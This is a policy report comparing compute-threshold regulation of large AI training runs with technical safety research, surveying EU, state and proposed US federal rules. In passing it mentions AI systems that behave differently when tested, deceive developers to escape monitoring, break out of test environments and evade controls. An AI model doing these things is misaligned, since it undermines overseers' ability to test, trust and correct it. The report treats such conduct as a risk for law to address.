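# Regulating large AI training runs and technical safety research: how the two compare

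## What are large training runs, and what is being compared?

A training run is the process of adjusting an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, step by step in response to data. The most capable models come from a small number of very large runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies have. Some governments and researchers therefore want to reduce the dangers of AI by regulating these runs. Developers would have to disclose them, test the resulting models, obtain permission, slow down or stop. Others favour technical safety research, the scientific and engineering work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to show whether they do. Most people in the field want some of each, but they disagree about which matters more and where additional money and people should go.

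### The stages of training

Meta's technical paper on its Llama 3 language models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it does not yet follow instructions as an assistant should.

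In post-training, Meta's engineers fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of two answers was better. They also added skills such as using software tools. They avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well, because those methods were less stable and harder to scale.

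That choice already looks dated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a longer training sequence. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts, a technique called distillation.

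After training, the developer runs the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Using more compute for inference can also improve performance. The smaller of DeepSeek's two models performed comparably to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it was allowed more compute to work through each problem, though it still trailed on harder tasks that involve acting over many steps.

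### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed during the run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

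For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token: two when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would occupy about 19,000 A100 chips for ten weeks at full speed, and a good deal longer in practice, since chips never run at full speed throughout. Meta reports a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

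Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters to process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, which has eight parallel "expert" blocks in each layer and sends each token to two of them. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for a given token, so it uses as much compute as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, although all 47 billion must be held in memory. For sparse models, the rule of thumb uses the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does in its own estimates. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. This gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas counting all the parameters would give a figure about 33 times too high.

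| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute by the rule of thumb | Parameters and tokens from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | *DeepSeek-V4* |

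Post-training adds to these totals, though how much is becoming harder to say. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. They advised regulators to leave it out. But capability improvements now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. As that continues, a count of pretraining compute alone will miss more of the total.

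### How large current runs are, and who can pay for them

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3.

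However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index of general capability. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and individual models depart from the trend. For example, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5.

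Even the published compute figures are often inferences. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. Many of those developers had not disclosed parameter or token counts, so Epoch estimated the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was labeled "speculative".

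In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars by dividing the total by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. They assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 and chips that achieve 15 to 35% of their top speed in pretraining. On those assumptions, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out above would cost roughly $43 million to $202 million. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models.

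The final run also accounts for the smaller part of a developer's spending on compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Final runs accounted for 12% of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Their share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

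Five developers stand out for their resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Large stocks of chips therefore exist elsewhere, but few others have the money and organisation to use hundreds of thousands of them to develop new models.

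### The two approaches

Rules on training runs range from light to severe. A disclosure rule requires a developer to tell a regulator or the public that it plans or has completed a large run, and what precautions it took. A testing rule requires evaluations before the developer releases the model or uses it internally. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Licensing requires permission before training or release. A speed limit slows the growth of capability without stopping it, for instance by restricting how much larger each year's runs may be. A cap sets an amount of compute that no one may exceed. A ban forbids certain runs outright, and a pause forbids them temporarily.

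Rules on large training runs commonly apply above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter for deciding which models to scrutinize, but concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

Technical safety research has several branches. Alignment research looks for ways to train models to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Evaluation researchers design tests of AI systems and study when the results can be trusted. AI control researchers design monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Safeguards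 research aims to stop users from extracting dangerous help. Findings from this research can feed into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

The rules change which training runs take place, when, and on what conditions, while the research changes the resulting models or what people know about them. Evaluations are part of both, because a law that requires testing needs tests that work.

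### Five kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the report mentioned above. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in the field of chemical and biological weapons.

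Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot correct or stop it. According to the same press release, some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. This falls short of loss of control, but it would make the early signs harder to detect.

Theft of model weights occurs when a criminal group, a rival company or a foreign state copies a finished model's parameters, also called weights. A training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but its product is a set of files. Anyone who takes them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards.

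Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group gains through AI an economic, political or military advantage that nobody else can check. Computing power is already unevenly spread between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report Epoch figures in which 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Diffuse social harm builds up across millions of ordinary uses, without a single attacker or accident causing it. The usual examples are lost jobs, unreliable information, biased decisions and excessive dependence on AI advice. Heim and Koessler observe that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so the models' failures have larger consequences.

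These classes overlap. Theft, for example, is harmful mostly because it makes misuse or a shift of power possible. The classes are still worth separating, because a measure that greatly reduces one risk may have no effect on another.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Which is better, regulation or research?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ. Let R(g, s) be the risk that remains when society puts effort g into regulating training runs and effort s into technical safety research.

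The total value of an approach is all the risk it removes. For rules, this is R(0, s) − R(g, s), or how much risk would rise if the rules vanished and the research stayed. People are asking about total value when they ask whether humanity could get through the development of advanced AI without regulation, or without alignment research.

To compare marginal value, we ask how much R would fall if a funder added a little more to g, and how much it would fall if they added the same amount to s. An approach can have a large total value but a small marginal one, because others have already done the most useful work or because something other than money limits it. Marginal value is harder to calculate for legislation because a bill either passes or fails. An extra year of policy work often changes nothing visible, and its value is that it slightly raises the chance that a good law passes.

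Personal fit concerns what a particular person should work on. That depends on the marginal value of each field multiplied by how productive the person would be in it, and on whether someone almost as good would otherwise have taken the job.

The answers can differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose strong rules would reduce risk by ten percentage points in total and research would reduce it by six. Suppose also that one more typical worker would reduce risk by 0.001 points in policy and 0.002 in research. Rules then have the greater total value, but a funder choosing where to add one typical worker should choose research. A lawyer who would be five times as productive as the typical policy worker, but no better than typical at research, should still go into policy, where she would reduce risk by 0.005 points instead of 0.002.

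The two approaches are also hard to score separately, because the value of more g may depend on how much s there already is. For example, a testing rule achieves little without good tests, and a good safety method achieves little if developers are free to ignore it. Where that dependence is strong, the two total values do not add up to the total reduction in risk, since the same improvement may be counted in both.

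## What do laws already require of developers that train large models?

Four laws apply, or will soon apply, to the companies that train the largest models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four require developers to assess the dangers of their models and disclose what they find. None requires developers to get permission before they start training. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies on voluntary agreements with the companies.

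### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains how the Commission interprets the Act, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must document how they trained them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

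Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models in capability and so poses systemic risk, meaning that it could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold until the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

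A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of the point at which "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The duty can therefore arise while a run is still being planned. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that notification may be due before training is complete. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on how to govern AI after training, describes the existing rules as imposing obligations once the run is complete, but this duty can apply earlier.

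In its notification, the developer sends the information that shows the model meets the threshold, but Article 52 does not require it to wait for a reply before it continues training.

The remaining duties concern the model itself. The developer must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Other duties are to report serious incidents and to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), another law firm's guide, notes that the developer must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market.

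The phrase "placing on the market" covers more than a public launch. The Commission reads it to include internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service for customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is therefore unclear how the Act applies to a very large model that a company keeps for its own research. Ansari cites legal work finding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical duties remain undeveloped.

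The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. For the first year after the duties took effect, it had offered to work informally with developers, especially those that adhered to its Code of Practice, which sets out one accepted way to comply. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

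According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may also request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These powers mostly concern access to the European market. The article does not mention stopping a training run, although a regulator might try to interpret its open-ended phrase "mitigation measures" to include that.

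### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

California's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had numerical estimates that high. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, whereas Heim and Koessler advise leaving post-training out. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

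A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to use that much compute on. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

The law mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological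 or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

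The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as such an incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Employees who work on these risks may report dangers to the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

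The statute lets the company write most of the standard it must meet, and does not set the level of danger at which a developer must act. According to its findings, the major developers had already published voluntary frameworks. The law adds a penalty for breaking them, and for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company violates the law if its framework promises to stop training after a particular test result and it then carries on. However, it may weaken the promise beforehand if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

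The law gives no official the power to halt a training run. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. By comparison, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $240 million to $1.1 billion under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip rents and efficiency. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but it faces no fine under that clause.

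### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and imposes much the same duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the think tank CSIS, finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, but New York's law has no whistleblower protection. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

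Illinois's SB 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory, with annual audits from 2028. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so the public there depends mainly on the company's own account of its models. Both states had considered a stricter rule. California's legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill began with a similar requirement, which was dropped after fierce opposition.

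None of these three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely. That was the most disputed provision of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while the more modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. This helps explain why the laws have so little to do with whether a training run should happen.

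The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the US government on training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs they were still planning, and to share the results of safety tests. It did not require them to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no similar federal reporting duty has replaced it.

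The Trump administration came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that models with significant security implications should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

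The June order was voluntary. Companies that take part give the government access to their models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that assesses AI models, made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate export-control directive that month, which restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, was compulsory, but it applied to finished models.

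On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems
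- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord's terms cover training itself, but they are not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Several executives who attended the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both satisfy it with audits of very different depth.

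The administration announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At its first meeting, it assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

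On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, said the force had set the auditor deadline, whereas the White House statement says the companies agreed to it. Either way, the accord has no penalty for missing it.

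### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | When they apply | Sanctions and powers to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; secure the model | Notification within two weeks of knowing the run will cross the threshold; evaluation before release; incident reports afterwards | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
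| California SB 53 | Starting a run intended to exceed 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents and internal risks | Developer status from the start of training; model report at release; incidents usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to halt a run |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce risks; report incidents | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no shutdown provision |
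| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, on lines similar to California and New York | Safety framework and risk assessment, plus compulsory outside audits | Annual audits from 2028 | No shutdown provision |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report training plans and test results to the federal government | Before, during and after training | None now: Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
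| June 2026 order | A company's choice to take part | Give the government access to the model | Before release | None for staying out |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, a checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment; auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |

The middle columns show that few of these duties apply before a run begins. The EU's notification requirement is the only duty now in force that clearly can fall due before training starts. California's law applies from the start of training, but it requires documents from the developer rather than a decision from the state. Most of the other duties concern a model that already exists. Ansari adds that none of the threshold regimes he reviewed, including the EU's and Executive Order 14110, attaches any obligation to the compute that a model uses after training.

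### One developer's obligations

Suppose Northmere, an invented company headquartered in California with annual revenue of $2 billion, has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. On 1 February 2027 it reserves the chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training begins on 1 March and lasts 100 days at a steady 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. After some weeks of post-training and internal use, Northmere releases the model in the United States and the EU on 1 September.

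The run passes the EU threshold on its fifth day and California's on its fiftieth. Neither date matters much, because both laws take account of what the developer plans to do. Northmere's calendar looks like this:

- By 15 February 2027, it notifies the European Commission. It has known since it reserved the chips that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks run from 1 February. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, though at twenty times the threshold it would need a very unusual model.
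- On 1 March, it becomes a large frontier developer in California. Its safety framework should be on its website, and the protections for whistleblowers apply. New York's law will have been in force for two months, so the company should write the framework to satisfy both states.
- From the summer, as staff begin to use the model, it sends California summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
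- Before 1 September, it completes the evaluation and adversarial testing that the EU requires. It must also have its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data ready, and a representative in the EU.
- By 1 September, it publishes California's transparency report. A longer document, such as the system card that developers often release with a model, can contain it.
- After release, it reports serious incidents to the EU without undue delay, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It reviews its California framework at least once a year.
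- In 2028, it has its first annual outside audit under Illinois's law, assuming that it meets that law's test of size.

Federal law adds no requirements to this list. Northmere may offer CAISI access to the model before release. Northmere did not sign the accord, so the December deadline for hiring an auditor does not apply to it.

In the California entry for 1 March, Northmere becomes a frontier developer when training starts. But the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" on more than 10^26 operations, so during its first such run the company arguably has no frontier model for the framework to cover. A cautious lawyer would still advise it to publish the framework before training starts, because publishing late could cost up to $1 million and publishing early costs almost nothing.

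These rules have limits when a run produces a dangerous result partway through. Suppose that in April, Northmere's engineers test a partly trained model and find that it gives expert help with biological weapons. The Commission knows about the run and can ask questions, but its clearest powers apply to models on the European market, and this one is not on it yet. California's attorney general could sue if Northmere had promised in its framework to stop after such a result and continued anyway. The state could recover at most $1 million for that violation, while the run costs hundreds of millions. If the framework contained no such promise, continuing would not in itself break SB 53.

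The decision to continue would therefore rest almost entirely with the company. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills now before Congress would let federal officials block dangerous models, and that California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns.

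## What would it take to license, slow or ban large training runs?

Lawmakers, company executives and researchers have proposed stronger rules, which differ mainly in how early the government could act. Under the mildest, an official could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Others would require approval before a model is released, limit how fast capability grows, or halt development until a regulator is ready. The strictest would ban certain systems permanently or cap the size of training runs worldwide. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Any bill the outgoing US Congress does not pass lapses in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

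### Emergency orders

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system it deemed capable of causing catastrophic harm. It would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

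The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. At the chip rents and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, $100 million pays for roughly 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill could reach somewhat smaller runs than California's law does. As chips get cheaper, the same sum will buy more computation, so a run will have to be larger to meet the threshold. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation. Several advocacy groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, back the bill.

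On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill came only seven weeks after a discussion draft, which is fast for Congress. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers development, the secretary could use it during a training run, which no American law in force allows.

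Anthropic has promoted a narrower version, a draft bill its representatives showed lawmakers in October 2026. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency or official could suspend development or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

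Under all of these powers, development stays lawful until the government identifies a danger, and a company would presumably get an order lifted by removing that danger. This suits risks that officials can identify, such as a model that has already broken into another company's systems. It works less well when tests are inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, the government cannot easily show that the risk is imminent, and the model stays in use.

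### Approval before a model is used

Licensing reverses that default, so an inconclusive test counts against the company. Hashim and colleagues compare three federal proposals that move toward licensing to different degrees: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

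| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| How the government controls models | It can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | No advanced model may be released without approval | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block a release |
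| Use inside the company | Not a central feature | Approval attaches to release | Testing comes before internal use as well as release |
| Limits on the speed of progress | None | None | The regulator can require them |

MONITOR comes closest to an ordinary licence. Hashim and colleagues regard it as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach, under which companies submit their models voluntarily. But a licence for release still lets a company train a model and use it internally. A model that writes code for its developer, runs experiments or has access to internal networks can cause harm before it is released.

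SAFE deals with that gap by testing models before internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy wants companies to show that they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

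The three bills differ most over who writes the safety standard. On 16 September, more than a dozen organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards set by the government. They called this a minimum requirement and also asked for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). SAFE would meet that requirement, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not because it has no binding federal standards.

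Supporters of FRONTIER's approach doubt that officials can write good standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, argued in a statement on the original bill, published by Capitol Releases, that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. He would rather have verification organisations compete and have the government hold them responsible for real-world outcomes. Under the original bill, an under secretary of commerce would license these organisations. But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its own licence would have to outweigh that, and regulators have no record of outcomes for judging how well a verifier guards against a catastrophe that has never happened.

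The original FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the version described in Trahan's 19 November summary would let more protective state laws stand. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

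SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of five times a year, the largest training run would by then be about 11 times as large as when the bill passed. The regulator needs some of this time to hire evaluators and write standards, but in the meantime the government would have only the emergency power.

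Another option is to license the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released an outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would renew their charters every ten years, and their executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

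Jayapal models the plan on the supervision of national banks, and much of it concerns economic power. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the outline does not define "AI company". The definition would determine whether a bank or a car maker that trains its own models needs a charter.

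Even these approval schemes mostly apply once a model exists. Suppose that in April, Northmere, the invented company from the previous section, finds that its half-trained model gives expert help with biological weapons. Under MONITOR, Northmere could not release the model without approval, but the approval requirement would not stop it from finishing the run. Under SAFE, evaluators inside the company might learn of the result within days, and the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order. Neither scheme would have required Northmere to get permission before it began training on 1 March.

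### Speed limits

SAFE is the first bill to include a speed limit on AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. The draft would let CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

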